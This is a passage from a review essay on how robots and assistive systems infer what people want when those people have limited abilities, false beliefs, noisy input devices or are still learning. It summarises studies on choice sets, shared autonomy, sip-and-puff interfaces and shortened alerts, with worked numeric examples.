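Someone who moves a cup across a table and keeps stopping to straighten it makes many small corrections. A simpler version of the movement leaves some of them out, so the cup tilts further, and the real demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup level by comparison. In the coffee example, with β at 4 as before, suppose every simpler version ends with an empty cup. The robot's list is then 0 and 25%, which happens to be the true set, and its belief in "keep" is 0.73. If the robot generated the alternatives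 with random noise alone, they could also include a half-full cup. With 0, 25 and 50% on the list, its belief would stay at 0.50.

Jonnavittula and Losey first tried the method on four simulated tasks, each with a user of limited abilities and a short list of goals the user might have. In one, the user steers a dot around lava but sees only the area near the dot. In two others, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, the user can change commands only so often, which imitates human reaction time. In the last, the user guides three race cars through an obstacle course but can steer only one at a time. The simulated users ranged from erratic to reliable. The full algorithm used poor demonstrations to recover what the users wanted. Compared with a robot that knew the true choice set, a robot that assumed every movement was possible was more confident, while the full algorithm and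 a version that used only random noise were less confident.

In the user study, ten students faced a similar situation. They carried the coffee, dropped rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, and stacked a marker. The arm had to rotate to reach the bin, but the joystick controlled only the gripper's position. In the marker task, the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task, and the same three kinds of robot learned from these demonstrations. The researchers measured the error in the estimated reward weights and the regret, or the true reward lost by acting on the estimate instead of what the student really wanted.

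The robot that assumed every movement was possible learned to reproduce the demonstrations, including their faults. The full algorithm did better than either alternative, with low error and movements close to the best possible. After watching what each robot had learned, the students also rated the full algorithm higher (p < 0.01), and one called it "the only one I would trust".

The noise-only robot also underestimates people, yet it did worse than the full algorithm, so it matters which alternatives are on the list as well as how short the list is. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that their method has settings that may need tuning for each environment. The participants were 22 years old on average, and their limits came from the joystick and the robot arm. A person limited by an injury or a tremor might make different errors.

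### Why Freedman and colleagues prefer long lists

Freedman and colleagues advise using longer lists of a person's options because these make the worst error in their simulated grids rarer. In that error, the list both leaves out options the person has and includes better ones they don't have. The propositions in favour of short lists don't cover this case, because they compare lists that only add options with lists that only omit them.

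The algorithm built on those propositions can still produce the combination. Its sparser versions are based on the idea that every command takes effort and intention. If a user's tremor adds unintended commands, a sparser version removes some of the tremor and might deliver a half-full cup. The robot's list then becomes 25% and 50%, while the user's real options are 0% and 25%. The 25% they delivered is now the worst option on the list, and the belief in "keep" falls to 0.27. The user study did not test this case, because the noise in the marker task affected the arm's motion and not the students' commands.

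Assuming a long list of options works well when the person can reach the best one. Suppose another user can deliver either 75 or 100% of the coffee, and delivers 100%. A robot with the true list reaches a belief of 0.73 in "keep", because the user turned down only one option, which was slightly worse. A robot that assumes all five options reaches 0.98, which is closer to the truth, because every option it adds is worse than the one the user chose.

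If the same user wanted to empty the cup, the long list would mislead the robot. The user could deliver at most 75%, and the robot's belief in "keep" would be 0.88 with all five options, compared with 0.27 with the true list. The harm from overestimation therefore depends on what the person wants as well as what they can do. It is greatest when the person cannot reach the option they most want, and many people need an assistive device for that reason.

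Assuming that people have options they lack can distort estimates of their preferences. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options, then estimated the weight they put on one feature. The true weight was 2. When a tenth of the people lacked one randomly chosen option, but the model assumed that everyone had all five, the estimate fell to about 1.78. When that tenth instead lacked their favourite option, and it was much better than their next choice, the estimate fell to about 1.26.

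The survey also at least partly supports short lists of options. Under the economists' version of the Boltzmann rule, adding unavailable options biases the estimates, but omitting real ones need not if the sampling correction that Guevara discusses is made. The algorithm in *I Know What You Meant* makes no such correction, and it picks alternatives because they resemble the demonstration or are simpler.

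The guarantee that underestimation at worst teaches the robot nothing is also weaker when people choose noisily. Suppose someone who can deliver any of the five amounts wants to keep the coffee but delivers 75% by mistake. A robot that knows all five options then assigns "keep" a probability of 0.88, while one that thinks the person can deliver only 75% or 100% assigns it 0.27. This error would fade over many runs, because the same person delivers a full cup 2.7 times as often as a three-quarter-full one. If the robot instead overestimates the coffee drinker, more data only makes it more confident in its mistake.

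### Opposite results on confidence

The two papers also report opposite effects on confidence. In the experiments by Freedman and colleagues, when the person could take the best option, lists that left options out lowered the entropy of the robot's belief by 0.256 on average, and lists with extra options raised it by the same amount. The robot also tended to be less sure than it should have been when the extra options included a better one that the person could not take.

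| | Freedman and colleagues | Jonnavittula and Losey, proofs | Jonnavittula and Losey, simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person chooses | always the best option | always the best option | noisily, with varying β |
| How the robot expects them to choose | noisily | always the best option | noisily |
| Source of the choice sets | random draws from routes that are best for some wish | any pair in which one set contains the other | limits on sight, reaction time or control for the person; all movements, or altered demonstrations, for the robot |
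| Assuming too much makes the robot | too unsure | too sure | too sure |
| Assuming too little makes the robot | too sure | too unsure | too unsure |

Both sets of simulations used a robot that expects noisy choices, so that feature cannot fully explain the conflict between their results. The simulations differ in how the person chose, where the choice sets came from, the tasks, and the person's possible wishes. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time. Jonnavittula and Losey cite the earlier experiments but don't discuss the conflict.

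The coffee example shows only that both effects are possible under the Boltzmann rule. Adding only a half-full cup to the true list leaves the robot undecided. If the robot instead assumes all five options, it becomes more confident than it would be with the true list, but it settles on the wrong wish. The example does not explain why the average results in the two papers are opposite.

Caution about β, the steadiness of a person's choices, has firmer support. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) recommends estimating β from tasks where the person's goal is known, and setting it too low rather than too high if that is impossible. The paper proves that if a person chooses perfectly, the true wish remains among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. If the person chooses badly, the probability of that choice under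 the true wish shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. In a study with seven people who gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery interface, a fitted β worked better than the default value of 1.

Lowering β does not correct for a wrong choice set. If the robot in the coffee example assumes the person has all five options and uses a β of 1 instead of 4, its belief in "keep" still falls to 0.08 after five quarter-full cups.

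### Ways to avoid choosing a side

Later methods try to depend less on a guess about the whole choice set. The method in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) ignores the person's commands and learns only how close each moment of a demonstration is to the goal. The robot then practises and earns a reward for getting closer. In a test on a real robot arm, people gave demonstrations using a joystick that moved one axis at a time. A robot trained to imitate them took 100 seconds to pick up an object, while one trained with the new method took 12. The method assumes that the person reaches the right goal by a slow route. That would suit someone who has to keep switching joystick modes, but the coffee drinker never reaches the goal, so the robot would treat a quarter-full cup as what they wanted.

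Another approach is to set a limit on how far a person might fall short of the best result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps every wish under which each person's behaviour comes within a given margin of the best possible. If the coffee drinker wants to keep the coffee, a quarter-full cup falls short by 0.75. If they want to spill it, the same cup falls short by 0.25. A margin of 0.75 or more keeps both wishes, so the robot can't tell which is right, while a margin between 0.25 and 0.75 leaves only "spill". The designer still has to decide how much to expect of the user.

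*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) lets a robot replace each recorded action with a nearby one the person may have meant, then look for the simplest behaviour that fits. Designers allow larger changes for novices than for experts. In tests that included air hockey, with demonstrations from 20 people, the method produced better behaviour than copying the demonstrations. It should work well for scattered errors such as occasional misses. But if a joystick tilts the cup the same way every time, the tilt is already a simple, consistent pattern, so the method would probably preserve it.

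*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) faces a similar difficulty. Its robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, explains in words what it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that address the gap. In simulation and a user study, the robot learned people's preferences better from these targeted requests than from random ones. But a user's physical limit can keep a feature nearly constant, and the robot would then mistake a steady tilt for a strong preference. Even if it did ask, the user might be unable to give the demonstration it requested. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose pairs of movements for the person to compare, instead of asking for demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulation that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people chose erratically, but less informative when they chose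 reliably.

These results concern how a robot should interpret what a person does, not how much help it should give. A robot that has correctly learned that its user wants to keep the coffee could carry the cup, correct only the tilt, or leave the user to practise with the joystick. Assuming the user can do less than they can may keep the robot from ruling out the right explanation of their actions while it is learning. Once it starts to help, though, the same assumption could lead it to take over movements the user can make, and people who receive too much help may put in less effort.

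## What happens when the system is wrong about what a person knows?

People act on what they believe, so an observer who assumes they know all the facts can mistake a sensible action for a sign of strange preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who takes a longer route than necessary to a vegetarian café and passes a closed noodle shop on the way. If the walker thought the shop was open, they probably wanted noodles, but if they knew it was closed, perhaps they enjoy long walks.

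Suppose the walker is equally likely to prefer noodles or the café. The favourite meal is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and taking the longer route subtracts 0.5. With β at 4, a walker who wants noodles and thinks the shop is open takes the longer route 88% of the time. A walker who wants the café, or who knows the noodle shop is closed, takes it by mistake 12% of the time. If an observer sees the walker take the longer route and assumes the walker knew about the closure, the probability that the walker prefers noodles stays at 50%. It rises to 88% if the observer assumes the walker thought the shop was open, and to 81% if the observer considers both beliefs equally likely.

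Evans and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates the walker's beliefs and wishes together. It also allows for people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. This gives another possible explanation for the detour, which is that the walker may be avoiding the temptation of a donut shop on the direct route to the café.

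Forty people saw a map of the route and wrote down why they thought the walker had taken it. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The algorithm ranked the same three explanations highest. This shows that its explanations resemble people's, but there was no real walker whose reasons could be used to check them. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

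Experience can correct a false belief but not a physical limit. The walker will probably not go back to the noodle shop tomorrow, while the joystick user who can deliver only a quarter of a cup of coffee will deliver the same amount again. A second day of observation should therefore help the system distinguish the two, as long as it allows for beliefs to change. If it treats beliefs as fixed, it may mistake the walker's new route for a change in food preferences.

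Uncertainty can also make people's wishes easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions that weigh one kind of mistake against another. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20% shows that getting wet is four times as bad for them as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Their choices when rain or sunshine was certain would not reveal this. But the observer still has to know which forecast the person saw. If the forecast was 20% and the observer thinks it was 50%, the observer will conclude that the person considers the two mistakes equally bad.

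### Controls that do something unexpected

Someone using a machine can also be wrong about what its controls do. An *internal dynamics model* is a person's belief about what their actions will cause. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimate this belief from the person's behaviour and use it to help them.

They start by recording what the person does on tasks where the goal is already known. They cannot learn the person's beliefs from the results of these actions, because the results follow the real dynamics and may surprise the person. They look instead for beliefs that would make the actions sensible. They assume that the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, choosing between actions by Q(s, a), the value the person expects from action a in state s. The *soft Bellman equation* connects this value to what the person thinks will happen next:

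$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Here T is the person's belief about which state s′ will follow, R is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. Standard methods assume T matches reality and solve for R. Reddy and colleagues know R on the practice tasks, so they solve for T. Their algorithm adjusts T and Q to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, while penalizing any difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

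Suppose a gripper has two buttons, and the user thinks button A moves it left when it moves it right. On a practice task the target is on the left, and the user expects a reward of 1 for moving towards it and 0 for moving away. The task has one step, so Q is the expected reward. A user who understands the buttons presses A by mistake 27% of the time, and one who has them swapped presses it 73% of the time. If the system starts by treating both kinds of user as equally likely, five presses of A raise the probability that the user has the buttons swapped to 99.3%.

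In the last step, the system carries out the effect the user intended. For a command aᴴ, it picks the real action whose result is closest to what the user expected, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$a=\arg\min_{a'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_{\text{user}}(s'\mid s,a^H)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a')\big)$$

When the user next presses A, the gripper moves left, even if the system doesn't know what the user wants there. But if the user has since worked out which button is which, this correction sends the gripper the wrong way. Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's belief stays constant, which they think is reasonable for someone who has practised with a device and still finds it unintuitive.

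One practice task is not enough, because the data would also fit a user who believed that every button led to the target. The researchers therefore use several tasks. They can also restrict the search to beliefs in which each command has an effect that some real command could produce.

They first tested the method on simulated users. On a grid of 49 squares, some users had mixed up their direction keys, either in the same way everywhere or differently from square to square. The algorithm identified the mix-up more accurately when it was the same everywhere. In another simulation, the user acted as if there were no inertia and kept overshooting the target. The algorithm learned this mistaken belief, and with its help the user went almost straight to the target. Using the learned beliefs, a standard method could also infer the users' wishes from their failed attempts. An algorithm that tried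 to learn beliefs and wishes at the same time did much worse.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order. With help, they succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also made 84 control changes a minute with help, compared with 18 without.

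The study compared the system's help only with no help at all, so it does not show that modelling beliefs made the difference. The algorithm mainly learned that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and its help cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. Simply slowing the spacecraft might have helped too. The researchers also could not check what the players believed. Someone who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly might play the same way. The system based each player's help on how earlier participants played, then checked that the player's own data led to the same model. It therefore corrected an error that all the players seemed to share, and the study does not show how well it would work for a user whose error was unusual.

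*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) provides independent evidence that such errors matter. In monkeys using a brain–machine interface, which turns neural activity into movement, a mismatch between the animals' internal models and the actual interface explained roughly 65% of their movement errors.

### People who are still finding out what they like

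A person can also be uncertain about their own wishes. Chan and colleagues model this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. Their experiments have four options, each with its own unknown chance of giving a reward of 1 instead of 0. In each of 50 rounds, the person asks for an option and the robot decides which one they get. Only the person sees the reward, so the robot has to learn about the options from the person's requests.

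The experiments used simulated people who learned in five different ways. An *ε-greedy* learner asks for the option with the best average so far, but picks at random 10% of the time. A *win-stay-lose-shift* learner repeats an option that has just given a reward and otherwise switches at random. *Thompson sampling* chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. An *upper-credible-limit* learner favours options that could still turn out to be good, with some randomness. The *Gittins index* is the best possible strategy for an endless version of the game in which later rewards count for less. The researchers compared these learners with a person who knows the best option but sometimes makes a mistake.

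Each robot was trained for one kind of person, then paired with every kind. The table gives the change in total reward compared with having no robot.

| Actual person | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | Upper credible limit | Gittins | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
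| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

When the robot assumed that the person already knew the best option, every kind of learner except the upper-credible-limit one did worse than with no robot. Chan and colleagues also tried having the person and robot take turns, and having the robot decide each round whether to act or let the person act. In these arrangements too, a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot in almost every case.

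A robot that knows the person is learning can still do harm if it is wrong about how they learn. It did harm in 11 of the 20 pairings in which it expected the wrong kind of learner. Assuming an ε-greedy learner was the safest choice, since it hurt only the Gittins learner. That learner did slightly worse even with the robot trained for them, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

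The win-stay-lose-shift learner gained most from the right robot, despite having a poor strategy. The robot can infer from a repeated request that the last option gave a reward, and from a new request that it did not. It can then compare the options carefully, which the person does not do. With the robot's help, this learner lost an average of only 3.5 points compared with always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unaided strategy. How much a person's requests reveal can therefore matter more than how well they choose. This is a problem for someone who keeps asking for the same option because the others are harder to request.

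When the robot could act first, it learned to give the person a range of options to try, watch what they asked for, and then choose what seemed to be their favourite. A robot that expected an informed person skipped the first step.

Nobody has shown that real people learn in any of these five ways when a robot is helping them, and Chan and colleagues call their simple strategies a significant limitation. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) also warn that help can leave people worse off than no help. Their method estimates how readily a user accepts suggestions and what the user does otherwise. They tested it in a toy environment, including cases where these estimates were wrong.

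### People who teach and people who just act

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may try to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call such a person *pedagogic* and someone who simply does the task *literal*. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

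Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees the person on the pavement. That probability drops to 33% if the robot expects a literal person, but to zero if it expects a pedagogic one, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. So if a literal person happens to choose the pavement and the robot expects a pedagogic one, it will conclude that grass is forbidden when it may be allowed.

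Milli and Dragan prove that expecting a literal person is the safer mistake in any task where the person and robot share the same payoff. Let U_PL be that payoff for a pedagogic person with a literal robot, and name the other pairs in the same way, with the person first. Then

$$U_{PP}\ge U_{PL}\ge U_{LL}\ge U_{LP}$$

The left-hand step holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person is trying to teach the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person does. The right-hand step holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

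The researchers checked this against recordings of 60 people moving through grids with coloured tiles that could be safe or dangerous. In half of the conditions, participants earned points only for their own route, while in the other half they also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. As expected, a pedagogic robot did badly with the people who were not teaching. But even with those who were, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant.

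One reason is that people told to teach did not all teach the way the model predicted. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people matched the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot still did better in the simulation, so this explains only part of the gap.

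Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people more accurately did not help either. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better prediction can even lead to worse inference. Suppose a person with wish A acts in way 1 twice and way 2 once, and a person with wish B acts in way 2 twice and way 3 four times. Only way 2 is ambiguous. One model gives it a probability of one third under both wishes, so the robot learns nothing from it. A second model doubles that probability under wish B and underestimates way 3. The first model makes the recorded behaviour four times as likely overall, but the second gives the true wishes a higher joint probability, 14.8% against 12.5%, because way 2 does come more often from wish B. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' proof that better prediction lowers the upper bound on the average inference error, since the error can still rise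 while staying below that bound.

Lazarski and Fisac defend pedagogic robots with their block-building game, in which a block at the side suits both the L and the other shape, while a block on top suits only the L. A robot that expects a literal person always builds the L if it starts by giving the other shape less than a one-third chance. Their pedagogic robot adds one round of reasoning, interpreting the person's move as if they had foreseen how the first robot would respond and chosen the more useful move. It therefore takes a side block to mean the other shape and a top block to mean the L.

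Suppose 70% of people want the L, 30% want the other shape, and nobody makes a mistake. The table shows the effect of a wrong assumption on how often they get the shape they want.

| | Person uses the signals | Person just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects signals | 100% | 65% |
| Robot expects someone who just builds | 70% | 70% |

The figure is 65% because half of the people who want an L and don't know about the signals place their first block at the side, and the robot then confidently builds the wrong shape. These figures fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, but they also support Lazarski and Fisac's reply that their robot gives people more control. The 30% who want the other shape can do nothing to get it from the robot that expects someone who just builds. They do get it from the robot that expects signals, and anyone who wants an L can learn to place a block on top.

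That reply assumes that people can learn and produce the signals. A user whose gripper cannot lift a block high enough to put it on top cannot ask for an L. The method also assumes near-perfect choices. Suppose the robot starts with a 30% belief that the person wants the other shape. If β, which measures how reliably a player picks the best action, is 1 for both players, a side block raises that belief to only 49%, so the robot still builds the L. If the person's β is 5, the belief reaches 93%. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of reasoning is enough only in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They tested the method by calculation, without human participants.

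### Alerts that leave something out

A machine that speaks to a person has to make a similar assumption about how they will interpret it. Das, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, designed an assistant that shortens its alerts when it thinks the listener can fill in the rest. RSA stands for Rational Speech Act, a theory in which listeners interpret an utterance u by combining what a speaker would say with what they already expect:

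$$L(p\mid u)\propto S(u\mid p)\,P(p)$$

S(u | p) is the chance that a speaker would use the words u for problem p, and P(p) is the listener's expectation of that problem. Suppose "battery low" could refer to drone 2 or drone 3. A listener who gives drone 3 a 90% chance beforehand will take the warning to mean drone 3 with 90% probability. The assistant can then leave out the drone's number and use the time for another warning. If the assistant is wrong and the listener was expecting trouble with drone 2, the probability that they think of drone 3 may be only 10%.

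The planner also predicts how each alert will change what the listener pays attention to and believes, and it plans several steps ahead to choose a sequence of alerts. Its first tests used simulated listeners, which interpret messages exactly as the theory predicts.

In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), Das, Demberg and Feit tested the planner with 114 people. Each participant watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and had three or four problems. A briefing beforehand covered either 75% or 30% of the problems. The planner chose the alerts for 58 participants. The other 56 had an assistant that described every problem in full, in order, until its speaking time ran out, and then could only beep.

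People with the planner caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for people with the other assistant. Nearly all the benefit came in scenes with the shorter briefing, where the rates were 86.0% and 74.5%. With the fuller briefing, they were 85.7% and 82.4%, not a significant difference. The planner had reserved time for problems that arose late and gave alerts for 83% of them, while the other assistant gave none.

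Participants coped well with the shortened alerts. Their first click was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% for someone relying on the words alone. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after a shortened alert ended than after a full one, but the alert was more than a second shorter, so they still responded sooner. They did not report more mental effort or frustration. Their understanding of the scene afterwards was no more accurate, though, which would matter if they had to hand over to a colleague.

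The study does not show how much of the gain came from shortening alerts, because the planner also chose which problems to mention and when. It also does not show that people relied on memory to work out every alert, since they could hear "battery low" and look through the four battery readings. However, their first clicks did go more often to problems they had expected, even after the researchers accounted for the displayed values.

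The experiment also leaves open what happens when the assistant is wrong about what a person knows. The planner's estimate was accurate by design, because the briefings determined both what participants had been told and what the planner assumed. Das and colleagues propose varying that accuracy in a later study. A deployed assistant would have to estimate what its user had noticed and remembered. In this experiment, a wrong estimate might have added a few seconds of searching the grid, but a user who cannot see the readings, or a chatbot user who doesn't know that a step is missing, may have no way to recover what the assistant left out.

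## What goes wrong when shared control misreads limited or unintended input?

Someone may know exactly how they want a robot arm to move but have no way to tell it. Candidates for wheelchair-mounted arms often use input devices with only two or three axes (Wang, Jiang et al., *Point and Go*, 2025), while the arms have up to seven joints. Under shared autonomy, the machine supplies the rest of the movement. It must infer what the user wants from a few crude commands, some of them unintended, and it often has to start moving before it can be sure.

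### Few commands for many movements

Most arms deal with the shortage of commands by *mode switching*. A two-axis joystick might slide the gripper across the table in one mode and tilt it in another, so picking up a cup and pouring from it takes several switches. A standard sip-and-puff device can add a wait to each switch, because the modes scroll past on a screen and the user breathes out when the right one lights up. The user then breathes in or out to move the arm back and forth. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes an alternative that gives each mode a short code, such as three sips for moving forward and backward. This avoids the wait, but one misread breath could select the wrong mode.

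People who cannot use their hands can also steer with head movements or their eyes. Gaze can pick out an object for the robot to fetch, but people also look at things they don't want. Brain and muscle signals need software to turn them into commands. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes these signals as noisy, low in bandwidth and highly variable, both between people and within one person. A brain–computer interface that works well in the morning may therefore misread more commands in the afternoon.

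Some of the difficulty comes from how a device's signals map onto movements. A pilot study in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* compared a joystick, a set of headrest switches and a sip-and-puff device. When the researchers restricted the joystick and headrest to the same commands as the sip-and-puff, people performed worse with both, and their behaviour became similar across all three devices.

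A better joystick mapping can help without the system guessing the user's goal. In Wang and colleagues' system, pushing the joystick forward moves the gripper in the direction it points, and pushing it sideways swings the gripper round. Eleven non-disabled people did three kitchen tasks in an average of 76.8 seconds with this mapping, compared with 111.9 seconds with standard modes. They switched modes 7.4 times per trial instead of 11.1.

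### How a wrong guess moves the arm

Many shared-control systems go further and infer what the user is reaching for. They start with a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table, and update the probability of each one after every command. Arbitration then combines the user's command with the machine's. Farhadi and colleagues give the common formula, known as *blending*:

$$u=(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}}+\alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

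Here u is the movement the arm makes, and α is the robot's share of control. The user has full control when α is 0, and the robot does when α is 1. Many systems raise α as their prediction of the user's goal becomes more certain.

Suppose a user wants the left of two objects. Because of a tremor, 30% of their presses go the wrong way, but the robot assumes that only 5% do. It starts by treating both objects as equally likely, then records one left press followed by two right presses.

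| Presses so far | Belief in "left" if the robot assumes 5% errors | Belief in "left" if it assumes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| left, right | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| left, right, right | 0.05 | 0.30 |

With the correct error rate, the probability of this sequence is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063 if the user wants the left object and 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 if they want the right one. The belief in "left" is therefore 0.063/0.210, or 0.30. With the assumed error rate, the two probabilities are 0.0024 and 0.0451, so the belief in "left" is 0.05.

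Now let α, the robot's share of control, be the difference between its beliefs in the two objects. The user sends no command while preparing the next press, so only the robot moves the gripper. If the robot assumes a 5% error rate, the gripper heads for the wrong object at 90% of the robot's full speed. With the correct rate, it would still head for the wrong object, but at 40% of full speed.

This user has about a 22% chance of pressing the wrong way at least twice in three presses, while the robot's model puts that chance below 1%. Random slips average out over more presses, and after eleven, the chance that most went the wrong way is only 8%. But the gripper may reach the wrong object long before then.

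### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until it is confident can also miss the moment when help is most useful. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had people use a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. A blending system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help. By then, users had generally turned the fork to point downwards themselves, which was the hardest part.

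The alternative that Javdani and colleagues propose plans for all the possible goals at once. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

Here b(g) is the probability that the user wants goal g. Q_g(x, u, a) is the cost of taking action a in state x, given the user's command u, and then reaching g in the best possible way. The calculation treats the user's goal as though it were about to become known, a shortcut called *hindsight optimisation*. The robot adds its movement to the user's command without scaling the command down.

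If one cup is ahead to the left and another ahead to the right, moving forward helps with both, so the robot can start forward immediately. Its sideways pull depends on the difference between the probabilities it assigns to the two cups. For the user with the tremor, it would pull right at 90% of full strength if it assumed that 5% of presses were errors, and at 40% if it assumed 30%, the same figures as with blending. Planning for several goals lets the robot help earlier, but it does not correct a misread press.

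Javdani and colleagues do avoid a related error by inferring the goal from the user's commands alone. If the robot inferred the goal from the gripper's path, it would count its own push to the right as evidence that the user wanted the right-hand cup.

Two studies compared the planner with blending. In the first, ten people with robotics experience grasped objects faster and moved the joystick less with the planner. But they felt less in control and tended to prefer blending, although the preference was not statistically significant. One user disliked the feeling that the planner had "a mind of its own".

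In the second study, 23 able-bodied people did the feeding task with direct control, blending, the planner and full autonomy. The planner led to more successful attempts than direct control or blending, and participants preferred it to blending. Full autonomy was the fastest, but the robot chose the bite, and some people objected that it ignored what they wanted to eat. On average, participants ranked direct control above both blending and full autonomy, though again the differences were not significant. But when the robot had misjudged the position of a bite, the planner kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

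*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. More robot autonomy improved people's performance but reduced their sense that they were the ones acting.

### Telling slips from commands

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, who wrote *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, distinguish the command a user meant to give from the one the device recorded. For each action a that the user might want, their system calculates

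$$p(a\mid\phi_m)\propto p(a)\sum_{\phi_i}p(\phi_m\mid\phi_i)\,p(\phi_i\mid a)$$

Here φᵢ is the intended command and φₘ the recorded one. The term p(a) is the chance that the user wants action a at this point in the task, p(φᵢ | a) describes whether the user knows which command produces that action, and p(φₘ | φᵢ) describes how reliably they can produce that command.

The researchers measure knowledge and physical control separately for each person. In one exercise, the person sees an action and selects the matching command. In the other, they see an instruction such as "soft puff" and try to carry it out. Someone who confuses the commands will do badly in the first exercise, and someone who has trouble regulating their breath will do badly in the second. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, attribute such errors to mistaken beliefs in their method for estimating internal dynamics models.

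Suppose a hard puff moves the robot, a soft puff switches modes, and two users both know this. At this point in the task, each user has a 95% chance of wanting to move. When the first user tries to puff hard, the device records a soft puff 20% of the time, compared with 2% for the second user. Both produce soft puffs correctly 95% of the time. If the device records a soft puff, the probability that the user wanted to move is 80% for the first user and 29% for the second. A recorded soft puff is therefore probably a mistake if it comes from the first user, but probably intended if it comes from the second.

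The system intervenes only if the recorded command differs from the one it infers and its uncertainty is below a set limit. A *filtering* version then blocks the command, while a *corrective* version replaces it with the one the user probably meant.

Ten people tested both versions with a sip-and-puff device, steering a simulated robot along set paths in 360 trials. Trials were shortest with corrective assistance, which also significantly improved the success rate and lowered participants' reported workload. Participants strongly preferred it. Trials took longest with filtering, probably because people had to stop and work out the right command. Without help, they could quickly correct a mode switch in the wrong direction by switching again. Successful trials took five mode switches, the minimum possible, with either kind of assistance, and up to fifteen without it. Participants felt more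 efficient with filtering than without help, even though their trials took longer.

These results depend on the system having access to the path, and therefore to the best next command. At home, a user might switch modes early to steer round a lamp. A system that predicted with high confidence that they wanted to go straight on would replace their deliberate command with the wrong one. The user may also not notice the correction, and so may not understand why the arm didn't follow their command. The paper mentions no participants with motor impairments. It suggests filtering for training, and correction for situations where success matters more, such as crossing a road in a powered wheelchair.

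### When no known goal explains the input

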